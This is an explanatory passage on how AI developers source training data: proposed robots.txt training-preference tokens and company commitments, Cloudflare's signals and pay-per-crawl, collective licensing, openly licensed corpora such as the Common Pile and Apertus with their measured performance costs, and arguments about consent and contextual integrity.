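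The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), a later version of the draft, warns that a rule in robots.txt shows only that a server supplied it. A company that reads the rule can't tell whether the author, the site's owner or a hosting platform chose it. In the Czech Republic and Slovakia, a platform usually chose it.

### One line for several companies

Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, took the definition that was closest to agreement and wrote a shorter proposal for training alone. On 30 October 2026 Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed that website owners use an ordinary robots.txt group, but put the name of a use where the name of a crawler normally goes. Kelley calls this name a policy token. On the radio hobbyist's site, the file might look like this:

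```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /manuals/
```

In the first group, the site's owner asks crawlers to stay out of the drafts. In the second, the owner asks AI companies not to train on anything except the manuals, which the owner prefers they do train on. The rule for the manuals takes precedence because it is longer, as in any robots.txt file since 2022. An AI company's crawler may still fetch the rest of the site, because the second group has no rules about fetching, so the token does not reduce the load on volunteer hosts' overloaded servers.

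As Kessler (2026) explains in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, AI training here means using a work to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. The definition excludes looking up a page to answer a question. It also seems to exclude training software that only recognises faces, so the token wouldn't have addressed the Flickr photographers' complaint of 2019.

Existing software can read the new group because Kelley added no new kinds of line. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that Google's robots.txt program discards lines it doesn't recognise, so it would need changes before it could use a Content-Usage line. The program can already read a group with an unfamiliar name, and a crawler that doesn't recognise the token skips the group as if it were meant for another robot. The double underscore makes a program that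 matches names loosely unlikely to confuse the token with a real crawler.

Companies do have to change how they treat the wildcard group. Ordinary crawlers fall back on it, but Kelley's draft forbids this for the token. A site that has blocked every robot for years has therefore expressed no preference about training, though its owner may assume otherwise. The rule also means that a site that opened its pages to every crawler in 2005 is not treated as favouring AI training now.

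A site owner who says nothing likewise expresses no preference. Kelley told the working group's mailing list that no robots.txt file published so far expressed one. A company that finds no preference has to fall back on the law or its own policy. In the EU, the owner may still have reserved the rights in some other valid way.

### What the companies promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft. Kelley wrote to the mailing list the same afternoon that Anthropic had started to implement it, as reported by Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Their timetables differ:

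| Company | When it will follow the token |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work has started, no date given |
| Google | 2027, or "early 2027" in its crawler documentation |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and says that the company's existing crawler controls will still apply. It doesn't explain what happens if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token. Meta made no commitment. Its spokesman Andy Stone said only that the company strongly supported publishers' ability to express preferences.

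If a site uses the token to refuse training and its robots.txt file has no rule for Google-Extended, Google will act as if the owner had disallowed Google-Extended, according to a post by John Mueller quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). Google-Extended also controls grounding, the use of web pages to support Gemini's answers, so the owner loses the chance of a link from Gemini. The owner can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to allow grounding without also allowing training.

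Microsoft lets a site refuse training while still allowing the Copilot assistant to quote and link to its pages. A site can also refuse both uses and stay in Bing's search results, or allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses.

The change could surprise site owners who already use Microsoft's older controls, the page tags NoArchive and NoCache. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that from 15 December 2026 sites with the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027. Owners have until 1 March 2027 to set new preferences if they want to keep their restrictions. Sasson points out that once Microsoft detects any of the new preferences on a site, it will ignore the old tags across the whole site. An owner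 who adds a refusal of training could therefore allow grounding on pages that the old tags had protected.

### Objections and replies

Cooper's first objection is that the proposal has no official status. Anyone can submit such a draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group had already adopted its own drafts by rough consensus, but hadn't yet considered Kelley's. If four of the largest companies follow the token and website owners start using it, it may become the standard in practice, whatever the group decides. Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

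The companies can fairly answer that the official process had missed its deadline by more than a year. Google said the token lets website owners use the agreed definition now, while talks on the rest of the vocabulary continue. Cooper accepts that a single rule is useful to owners who are tired of updating lists of crawlers, and that more crawlers could read it immediately than could read the working group's version.

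Cooper's second objection is harder to answer. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market, and the working group had a provisional definition of search. The companies could have used the same method to let owners accept search and refuse training in two short groups. Without a search preference, the token gives publishers no new control over AI answers, which worry many of them more than training because answers can replace visits to their sites. Microsoft's grounding control partly addresses this, but only for Microsoft.

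Springer also objected that training stays permitted unless the owner refuses. Under Kelley's draft, an owner who says nothing has expressed no preference, which isn't quite the same as permitting training. But Springer is right about the effect, because companies that believe the law lets them train on public pages will keep doing so when they find no refusal.

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing". The four companies haven't promised to stop buying pages from outside scrapers or taking them from Common Crawl. Springer noted in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) that developers can get articles through the free credits of services such as Exa and Parallel much faster than they can negotiate a licence.

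Developers could close this gap fairly easily for Common Crawl. Its archive includes websites' robots.txt files, so they could look up the token before training on a stored page. Pages from a commercial scraper are harder to check unless the seller passes on the preference with the text. OpenAI addressed neither case in its announcement. Bannister still thought the token was worth having, as "one other arrow" among about 1,000 things a publisher now has to do.

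Some evidence that critics cite against robots.txt is weaker than it looks. ScalePost, a company that tracks AI crawlers, counted roughly a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publishers' sites in 30 days. Only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt, but that is about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each site. A crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages under the same rules, so the low percentage doesn't show that the companies ignored the file.

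### Cloudflare's signals and prices

Cloudflare had announced its own usage preferences, called Content Signals, a year earlier, in September 2025. They add a line to robots.txt with up to three settings. The setting *search* covers ordinary links and short excerpts, *ai-input* covers the use of a page in an AI answer, and *ai-train* covers training. A site owner who wants to allow search but not training writes "search=yes, ai-train=no". An owner who leaves a setting out neither grants nor refuses permission for that use.

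Content Signals therefore covered the uses that Kelley's token leaves out. Cloudflare also added them to the robots.txt files it writes for customers, which served more than 3.8 million domains at the time, and attached wording that describes a refusal as a reservation of rights under EU law. The design later became an Internet-Draft, the IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025). But no major AI company agreed to follow the signals when Cloudflare introduced them, and they have no effect unless the companies that crawl those sites follow them. The shared token, by contrast, started with commitments from four companies but almost no sites using it.

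In July 2025 Cloudflare also began a private test of pay-per-crawl, which lets site owners charge crawlers. An owner sets one price per page for the whole site and chooses whether each crawler gets free access, must pay or is blocked. When a crawler that must pay requests a page, Cloudflare responds with the price and the rarely used HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler can repeat the request and accept the price, or include a maximum price in its first request. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. Crawlers must sign their requests with a cryptographic key so that an impostor can't run up charges in another company's name.

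Pay-per-crawl charges for fetching a page, regardless of how the developer uses it. A developer pays the same for a page that its filters discard as for one used seven times in training. At an assumed price of one cent per fetch, a developer that kept one page in 80, as in *Olmo 3*, would pay 80 cents for each page it used.

A small price per page could also earn a site owner very little while costing a large crawler millions. At one cent per page, the owner of a 200-page site would earn $2 from each complete crawl. Common Crawl would have to pay $22 million for the 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 release, more than five times what its founder's family foundation gave it between 2007 and 2022. Owners could let nonprofit crawlers in free, but they would have to make an exception for them. Otherwise, prices would favour companies that can already afford their own crawlers.

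### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, lets websites publish a wider range of terms. Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com, and Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format for following news and blogs, launched it in September 2025. A website adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms. The terms can allow free use with credit, or require a subscription, a fee for each page crawled or a fee each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Ziff Davis were among the first supporters, and more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL by December 2025.

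RSL's founders also set up a collective to negotiate for its members, much as music societies license songs to radio stations. This could help small publishers most, since no AI company will negotiate with every blogger. But RSL's supporters were mainly sellers. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that the collective, which is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective, found its first buyer in November 2026.

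Yahoo pays the collective a blanket fee, and publishers receive a share based on how Yahoo uses their content. Leeds wouldn't disclose the amount but said the fee depends on the buyer's revenue, with the percentage rising as revenue grows so that new companies can afford to join. The licence covers Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout. Paying publishers by use is easier in search, where the software can record which pages it retrieved for an answer, than in training, where every page may have some influence on every answer.

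Mather Economics, a consultancy, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. Its economic model includes the effect of more training data on AI systems. Publishers might earn this much if the large developers joined, but Yahoo's decision is poor evidence that they will, because Yahoo was a publisher and an early supporter of RSL.

### CC signals

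Creative Commons wanted a way to ask for something in return without turning every use into a sale. It proposed CC signals in June 2025 as requests that could accompany a large collection, such as a museum's digital archive. All of them ask for credit. The holder of a collection can also ask AI developers for one of three contributions:

- Money or other help for whoever maintains the collection
- Support for the wider community that produces open material
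- Openness, meaning that the resulting AI system should itself be open

Creative Commons calls this idea reciprocity. It designed the signals to build on the AIPREF vocabulary, so that a website would refuse AI use in general but allow it for developers who met the request. A museum could use the last option to ask for something close to share-alike, which the ordinary licences probably can't impose on a model.

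The requests are vague, even though software is supposed to read them. A chatbot can credit a museum when it looks up one of the museum's pages, but a trained model can't identify the works behind most of its answers. It is also unclear how much support for the wider community would be enough. Creative Commons has relied mainly on social pressure, hoping that institutions with valuable collections would make the same requests together and that developers would come to see giving something back as normal. Developers of web crawlers once followed robots.txt for similar reasons, but they had little money at stake.

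The first proposal also had no signal for refusing AI use outright, which disappointed people who wanted Creative Commons to help them keep AI companies away from their work. In autumn 2026 Creative Commons was still developing the signals. It had also worked with RSL's founders on a payment option based on voluntary contributions, which provides a technical means of reciprocity before the signals are ready.

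### Private deals

While these systems looked for users, the largest publishers sold licences directly. The Associated Press signed one of the first with OpenAI in July 2023. The contracts are confidential, so most of the known sums come from news reports or company accounts:

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
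| *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years |

These prices cover more than training. News Corp's total includes credit for OpenAI's products, and Amazon is allowed to show summaries and excerpts of *New York Times* articles as well as train on them. A court or a blogger therefore can't use the prices to work out what it is worth to train a model on one page. But the deals show that developers will pay for recent material, dependable access and freedom from lawsuits, even when they could find a site's older pages in an archive.

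HarperCollins asked each author for permission and offered to split the $5,000 equally, so an author who agreed received $2,500. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to somewhat more per work before lawyers' fees, but it covered past copying and did not license future use. HarperCollins's is the only deal in the table known to have let individual writers choose whether to take part.

Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2021, provides Wikipedia's articles in a fast, well-organised feed with guaranteed service. Customers don't need to buy permission, because the licence already lets them copy the articles free. Google became one of the first customers in 2022, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as customers too. The service brought in $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, less than 2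 percent of the foundation's income. Its prospects depend on whether companies find the feed more convenient than crawling the same text without paying.

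## Corpora built only from permitted material, 2021 to 2026

In January 2024 OpenAI told a British House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Taken literally, that includes openly licensed text, which is also under copyright. It is more useful to ask how well a model performs when its developers use only material they have permission to use. Several groups have tried using only such material since 2021, but they disagreed about what counts as permission.

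### ROOTS and The Stack

In 2021, the AI company Hugging Face started BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers to build an open multilingual model. The researchers drew up a plan for governing training data in which hosts in different countries would store texts under local law, and a shared organisation would coordinate access and represent the people with rights in the material.

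ROOTS, the corpus they finished in 2022, followed a lighter version of this plan. The team asked providers for permission where it could, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate so it could treat each one differently. ROOTS holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. But 38 percent of it was filtered Common Crawl text that the team had kept for comparison with earlier models. Nobody had asked the people who wrote those pages for permission, so BLOOM, the model trained on ROOTS, is a poor test of how using only permitted text affects a model.

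The Stack, released in 2022 by a project of Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, had a clearer rule, taking code from GitHub only if the licence was permissive. The project accepted a few licences with mild share-alike conditions for the first version but dropped them from the next. Programmers could look up their code on a website and ask the project to remove it.

Few programmers asked for their code to be removed from The Stack. Before training its StarCoder2 models in late 2023, the BigCode project removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, at a time when GitHub had more than 100 million accounts. Most programmers had probably never heard of the dataset, so the low number doesn't show that they approved.

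The project couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Its terms require users to switch to the newest version, but nobody can easily check that they do. Derived datasets also preserve old versions. In 2025 the Swiss model Apertus was trained on code taken from version 1.2, which dates from early 2023, so its training data may still include code from programmers who objected later.

Version 2 of The Stack is about ten times as large as version 1, partly because it also includes files with no licence. Later projects that wanted only openly licensed code therefore had to filter The Stack again.

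### Common Corpus and the Common Pile

The French company Pleias built Common Corpus from text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues (2025) count almost exactly two trillion tokens. About 44 percent comes from digitised books and periodicals, and another 20 percent from government, legal and financial documents. Scientific papers and program code supply about 14 percent each. Web sources such as Wikipedia make up less than 4 percent. About half the text is in English and 14 percent in French.

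For old books, the Pleias team relied on libraries' statements that copyright had expired, or checked the author's dates itself. For science, it used the licences recorded in OpenAlex, a large catalogue of research papers.

EleutherAI, which made the Pile, built the Common Pile with a group of universities and companies. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, Stack Exchange answers and US books published before 1929. The team accepted licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, including share-alike licences but not non-commercial ones.

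Kandpal and colleagues first tested the collection by training several copies of a small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The copy trained on filtered Common Pile text beat the one trained on Common Corpus on every benchmark. The benchmarks were in English, which may have put Common Corpus at a disadvantage, since only about half of it is English. A copy trained on FineWeb, an ordinary selection from Common Crawl, scored highest on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile copy scored highest on school and science questions.

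They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters each. The first was trained on one trillion tokens and beat models of the same size trained with the same amount of compute, such as Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half the benchmarks. It was especially good at writing code. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2, although the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total.

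The Comma results are encouraging, but they make the data look slightly better than it is, because most of the rival models dated from 2023 and developers had since learned a good deal about filtering and mixing text. The small-model test is fairer because every model used the same method, and the unlicensed web text usually did better in that test.

### Old books and missing hobbies

Both collections reflect who publishes under open terms and whose copyright has run out. The Comma models were weak on HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the likely next step in an everyday situation. Kandpal and colleagues cite research linking good HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile has little of. Many people who write such pages never choose a licence, and some choose a non-commercial one.

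Many of the periodicals and books in Common Corpus are also old, dating back more than 80 years, and contain language about women and ethnic groups that most readers would now find offensive. Langlais and colleagues trained a program to find such passages, then removed or rewrote them. Scanning errors are common too. Pleias corrects them with a language model, which sometimes has to rewrite badly damaged text rather than restore it.

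That model is built on Meta's Llama 3, so a corpus meant to avoid undisclosed training data contains a little text from a system trained on such data. Kandpal and colleagues left out machine-written text because nobody has settled whether its publisher can freely license it.

### Licences the poster had no right to give

Anyone can upload someone else's article and label it as free to use. The label is invalid because only the copyright owner can grant permission, but a program that reads licences can't detect this. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". They tried to avoid it by using only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence.

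"The Common Pile v0.1" rejects some material that Common Corpus accepts. It treats OpenAlex's licence records as unreliable and excludes YouTube Commons, Pleias's collection of transcripts from videos marked with a Creative Commons licence. Its own transcripts come from 1.1 million videos on more than 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels.

Web pages were harder still, because a Creative Commons notice may apply only to one photograph on a page. The Common Pile team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for these notices, then manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept those where everything was under a suitable licence. The team left out small blogs with valid licences because checking them would have taken too long for the amount of text they offered. Langlais and colleagues did not include a general web collection because they found the notices too unreliable.

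Even careful checks miss some copyrighted material. A US government report, for example, is in the public domain but may quote a book that isn't. Many web corpora also carry an open licence that covers only the collection, as Common Crawl's terms of use do, and a developer can easily mistake it for permission to use the texts.

### Today's refusals and yesterday's crawls

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with a looser rule for web text. Its training data includes ordinary pages from Common Crawl unless the site has refused AI crawlers. Unusually, it also excludes pages from those sites that were collected before the refusal.

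In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) ranked websites by how much text they supplied to two large web corpora. They took the top million English and top million non-English domains, downloaded each site's robots.txt file in January 2025 and looked for rules against AI crawlers. If a site had such a rule, they removed its pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This filtering reduced the English tokens by about 8 percent and the non-English tokens by about 4 percent.

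Developers who use Common Crawl can therefore honour later refusals without waiting for the archive to delete its old copies. But the method can miss some refusals. The team treated a site as open if it couldn't get the site's robots.txt file, and it didn't look up sites below the top million.

Copies on other sites also survive. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the same filter to the FineWeb-Edu corpus. It removed the *New York Times*'s own pages, but the share of documents that had a run of 50 words in common with a *Times* page fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

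Images are harder to trace to their sources than text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the model that also learns from images and sound. In one collection of pages with images, the team removed about 2 percent of the material by excluding sites known to refuse permission. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed about 96 percent. Nearly all of the collection therefore counted as permitted only because the team had no record of those files. Some other image datasets no longer list the page each image came from, so the team couldn't apply refusals to them.

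The Apertus team also tries to limit how much training text the model can repeat by excluding about 2 percent of tokens, chosen at random, from the prediction task. The model still receives these tokens as context but is not trained to predict them, so when it starts to reproduce a passage, it tends to diverge from the original. In tests this largely prevented verbatim copying, even of texts that appeared 128 times in the training data.

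On the model page for *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI promises to handle data protection requests by updating the filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. But version 1.5 was trained starting from version 1.0's weights, so if a page was in the first version's training data, deleting it from the later data doesn't undo what the model had already learned from it.

### The measured cost

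The projects' results are hard to compare directly, because each group chose its own rivals and benchmarks:

| Corpus | Size | What counted as permitted | Model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS | 1.6 terabytes | Selected sources, some with explicit permission, plus filtered Common Crawl | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | First GPT-3, 175 billion | Roughly level in English |
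| The Stack 1.2 | 6.4 terabytes | Permissive licence, no opt-out | StarCoder, 15.5 billion | OpenAI model behind early Copilot | Roughly level on code |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Out of copyright or openly licensed | Test model, 1.7 billion | Same model on Common Pile text | Behind on every benchmark |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Same, with stricter checks | Test model, 1.7 billion | Same model on FineWeb | Behind on most benchmarks |
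| Common Pile | 8 terabytes | Same, with stricter checks | Comma, 7 billion | Models of equal size and budget | Ahead on more than half |
| FineWeb-Edu, filtered | 8% fewer tokens | No refusal in robots.txt | Test model, 1.5 billion | Same model, unfiltered text | Average 42.8 against 42.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 15 trillion tokens | No refusal in robots.txt, permissive code licences | Apertus, 70 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 65.2 against 75.9 on MMLU |

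Fan and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement of how obeying robots.txt affects a model's performance. They define a "data compliance gap" as the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training text respects refusals. They trained both models on 100 billion tokens and found almost no gap on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The compliant model scored slightly higher on average, but only because of one test, Winogrande, without which it is 0.3 points behind. Neither difference means much because each average comes from a single training run.

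They then also removed 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had opted out, and the average was still 42.6. This suggests that a general model can do without newspapers' own websites, though not necessarily without journalism, because republished articles and other sites' summaries of the news remained in the data.

The gap was clearer in medicine. When the researchers added the refused medical sites back near the end of a longer training run, scores rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on one set of medical questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on another covering health and science. A few large publishers supply much of the good medical text on the web, and fewer small sites can replace them. The models were small, and larger ones might lose more from missing sources because they remember more of the rare facts in their training text.

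The large Apertus model scored ten points below Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, although the two models have the same number of parameters and were trained on about the same number of tokens. Poor training settings seem to explain at least part of this deficit. Xu and colleagues later found that the large model's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes it, had probably been too low. The eight-billion-parameter Apertus, which followed the same permission rules, trailed the Llama model of the same size by less than two points.

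Respecting opt-outs has so far done little harm to model performance, but using only openly licensed text has greater drawbacks, especially weaker everyday knowledge and a smaller supply of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times the size of Common Corpus, which Langlais and colleagues, who built it, accept is suitable only for fairly small models.

### Distance from the frontier

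Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed some gaps. Before the final training that turns it into a chatbot, the eight-billion-parameter version averaged 53.1 percent on reasoning, mathematics and code. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 averaged 54.8 percent, and Alibaba's nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 averaged 71.9 percent. The largest Apertus scored 58.3 percent, while a Qwen model less than half its size scored 82.8 percent. Alibaba publishes its models' weights but not their training data.

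Restricting training data to permitted material probably accounts for only a small part of this gap. The published recipe for Olmo 3 describes no filter for material whose owners later refused permission, yet Olmo 3 trails Qwen by almost as much as Apertus does at the smaller size. Money, computing power and more intensive training on mathematics and code are likely to matter more.

Commercial models are further ahead. Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss company Artificialy estimated in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. Liip, a Zurich agency, put 20 questions to its city information service and rated 15 of Apertus 1.5's answers as good, compared with 19 of those from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing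 centre, that Apertus isn't meant to compete with frontier models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, a job for which control over the system matters more than the highest score.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) also has a narrower aim: making a model trained on unlicensed data less likely to copy long passages. It introduces TinyComma, a weaker 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile, and keeps the stronger model's output close to what TinyComma might have written. TinyComma did better than other open models of its size but worse than the larger Comma models.

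The Dutch project GPT-NL combines openly licensed text with private material that owners have licensed specifically to the project. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) documents only the open part. Individual agreements give the project clearer permission than a general licence would, but outsiders can't inspect the private texts the way they can inspect the Common Pile.

### Permission from people who never imagined training

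A valid open licence doesn't prove that the person who applied it wanted to help build AI models, as Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that most open licences cover uses in media and formats "now known or hereafter devised". This wording is better evidence that training is legally permitted than that it is morally acceptable. Someone who licensed a textbook in 2010 may have expected teachers to use it, even though they accepted that others would use it in unforeseen ways.

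The licence also requires credit. The Common Pile can include authors' names alongside their texts, but a model trained on those texts usually can't credit them. Authors whose main condition was attribution may therefore go uncredited in the product, even if the dataset names them.

The different rules can produce the opposite of what an author would expect. The radio hobbyist's licence forbids commercial use, which keeps the post out of the Common Pile. But the site has no robots.txt file, so Apertus's rule for web pages would let the post in, and Apertus is free for companies to use. The work of Wikipedia's volunteers, who allowed commercial use and asked for credit, appears in both collections.

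## Arguments about legitimacy and how to govern training data

The Apertus and Common Pile teams can both say they respected authors' wishes, but they disagree about what people agree to when they publish on the open web. Defenders and critics of the wider collection disagree about this too.

### Whether machines may read what people may read

Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, defends the collection by arguing that robots should be able to "read the books" for free, according to Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'*. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote, "You shouldn't need a permission slip to read a webpage", whether you use your own eyes or software. EFF also points out that copyright owners sued over photocopiers, video recorders and search engines before they sued over AI.

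EFF also argues that nobody could find the owners of billions of works, so requiring permission would leave AI to companies that own large libraries or can buy access to them. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* similarly calls the search daunting for the richest companies and impossible for smaller ones. EFF doubts that licensing money would reach creators, since artists rarely benefit from arrangements like the combined 18 percent stake that Spotify gave the major record labels.

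The comparison with a human reader works for access and for facts and ideas, but less well for how the material is used afterwards. Someone who reads the post about capacitors might repair a few radios, while a company that copies it along with every other repair guide can answer the questions of people who would otherwise have visited those sites. The argument about competition is stronger, but it probably overstates how many developers a permission rule would exclude. Volunteers and universities trained useful small models on the Common Pile, so such a rule might leave them further behind the largest companies without stopping their work.

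In a guide to blocking AI crawlers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation defended scraping for AI training as lawful but acknowledged that people might still find it "rude, gauche, or unpleasant". It said it would not block the crawlers from its own site, but welcomed tools that let other site owners block them.

### Silence and the timing problem

Most owners of web content never refused to let developers collect it for training, and some defenders of the practice treat this as agreement, as LAION's researchers did explicitly. A Slashdot commenter compared web pages to old furniture left at the curb, whose owner can't complain if an upholstery company takes it instead of a neighbour. Developers can add that owners have had a free way to refuse crawlers since 1994, and that nobody could ask billions of people one by one.

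Silence is good evidence of consent only if people know about the proposed use, can refuse it, and can expect the refusal to work. Blake Field, who sued Google over cached copies of his web pages, met these conditions because he knew about the caching and about the tag that would have prevented it. Few web authors met them for AI training before 2023.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, three years before its crawler had a name that website owners could block. Longpre and colleagues complain that the robots.txt convention requires owners to "correctly anticipate all agents who may crawl their domain". Owners could have blocked Common Crawl's crawler by name in 2012, but that would have meant withdrawing from an archive then known for research.

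Refusing after a page has been collected has limited effect. EFF's guide warned website owners that Google and OpenAI would not remove data they already had, and that the blocks wouldn't cover anything the owners had posted on social networks or forums. A later refusal also doesn't change a model already trained on the page.

Developers can do more to respect refusals when they train their next model, as the Apertus team showed by applying recent refusals to old crawls. Other companies could filter their data the same way, so they can't justify training new models on old copies of a site by saying that it refused only after it was crawled.

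Newspapers that left their paywalls open to search engines consented to search, which is poor evidence that they consented to AI products that may replace visits to their sites. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* notes that these newspapers could have built harder paywalls, but that with AI "reasonable trade-offs have, quite suddenly, become fully opened backdoors".

### Free for any purpose

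People who chose open licences gave much clearer permission. In *Misunderestimating openness*, the law professor James Boyle argues that "free means free", even for uses nobody contemplated. He compares openness to free speech and universal suffrage, whose supporters accept that some people will use them badly.

Boyle was replying to an essay by Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski of Open Future, a European think tank. They had promoted open licences for about 20 years and had come to think that the movement ignored power. Opening resources makes them easier for anyone to exploit, so in a market with a few dominant companies it mostly helps "those with the best means to make use of them". They call this the paradox of open, because openness challenges concentrated power and can also strengthen it.

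Boyle accepts that powerful companies gain more, but asks whether they would gain less if all information were proprietary. The history of the datasets supports him, because Google and OpenAI could crawl the web themselves, while LAION and EleutherAI depended on a free archive. But it also supports Keller and Tarkowski. Free data narrowed the gap between small and large developers, but it didn't give volunteers the computing power to train the largest models, and computing power was the greater expense.

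Boyle's defence also covers only work that its owner released on open terms, and most web pages were not released that way. Many free licences have conditions, too. A programmer who asked for credit agreed to unforeseen uses only if they give credit. A model that writes similar code without naming anyone doesn't meet that condition, even if the law excuses it.

### The norms of the original setting

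In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Helen Nissenbaum (2019) explains why people can object to a new use of information that was never secret. In her theory, contextual integrity, each social setting has norms about how personal information should move. She describes each movement by whom the information concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what condition it passes. If a patient tells a doctor about symptoms in confidence and the doctor sells the same facts to an employer, the doctor breaks the norm by changing the recipient and the condition.

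Nissenbaum uses this list to answer the claim that "public is public". Anyone could once go to the courthouse and read court records on paper. Putting them online changes who is likely to receive them and how, even though the records themselves stay the same.

The Flickr dispute fits her theory well. The people in the photographs stayed the same, but the sender changed from the photographers to IBM, the recipients from friends and browsing strangers to face recognition researchers, and the information from party snapshots to measurements of faces. These changes explain the photographers' anger better than copyright does, since many of them had licensed the copying.

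Nissenbaum holds that a use of information can break a norm and still be justified, because some new uses are better than the old practice. She compares the two by their effects on people's interests, on wider values such as freedom and fairness, and on the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear exposure may avoid doctors, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, some fan-fiction writers now restrict their stories to readers with accounts, which makes their archive worse at sharing stories.

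Nissenbaum's theory is harder to apply to the rest of a training corpus because it concerns personal information, and a post about capacitors, for example, contains little. *Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2024) extends the approach beyond privacy, but mainly to AI developers who ignore the norms of the settings where people use their systems. Nissenbaum also presumes in favour of established practice, and by 2019 researchers had been copying web pages in bulk for years. Applying her theory therefore requires deciding whether the relevant norm is the researchers' or that of the people who wrote the pages.

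Anupam Datta, one of Nissenbaum's collaborators, has urged her to add a sixth item to the list, how the recipient uses the information, and she increasingly agrees. Robots.txt also leaves out how information is used, and engineers have spent years trying to fix this with usage preferences.

### What contributors got back

Another objection is that people shared because they received something in return, such as readers or answers to their own questions, and that this exchange can fail. In *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026*, Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, and David Pham (2026) trace this worry to around 2015, when Google began to show text from Wikipedia in its own results. A company that keeps readers away from Wikipedia in this way may weaken the source it relies on.

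The number of new questions on Stack Overflow reportedly fell by about 78 percent in the year to late 2025. The site's owner did better than its contributors. *A boarded-up high street*, from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, reports that Stack Overflow's traffic fell by 40 percent in one year while its revenue rose by 17 percent.

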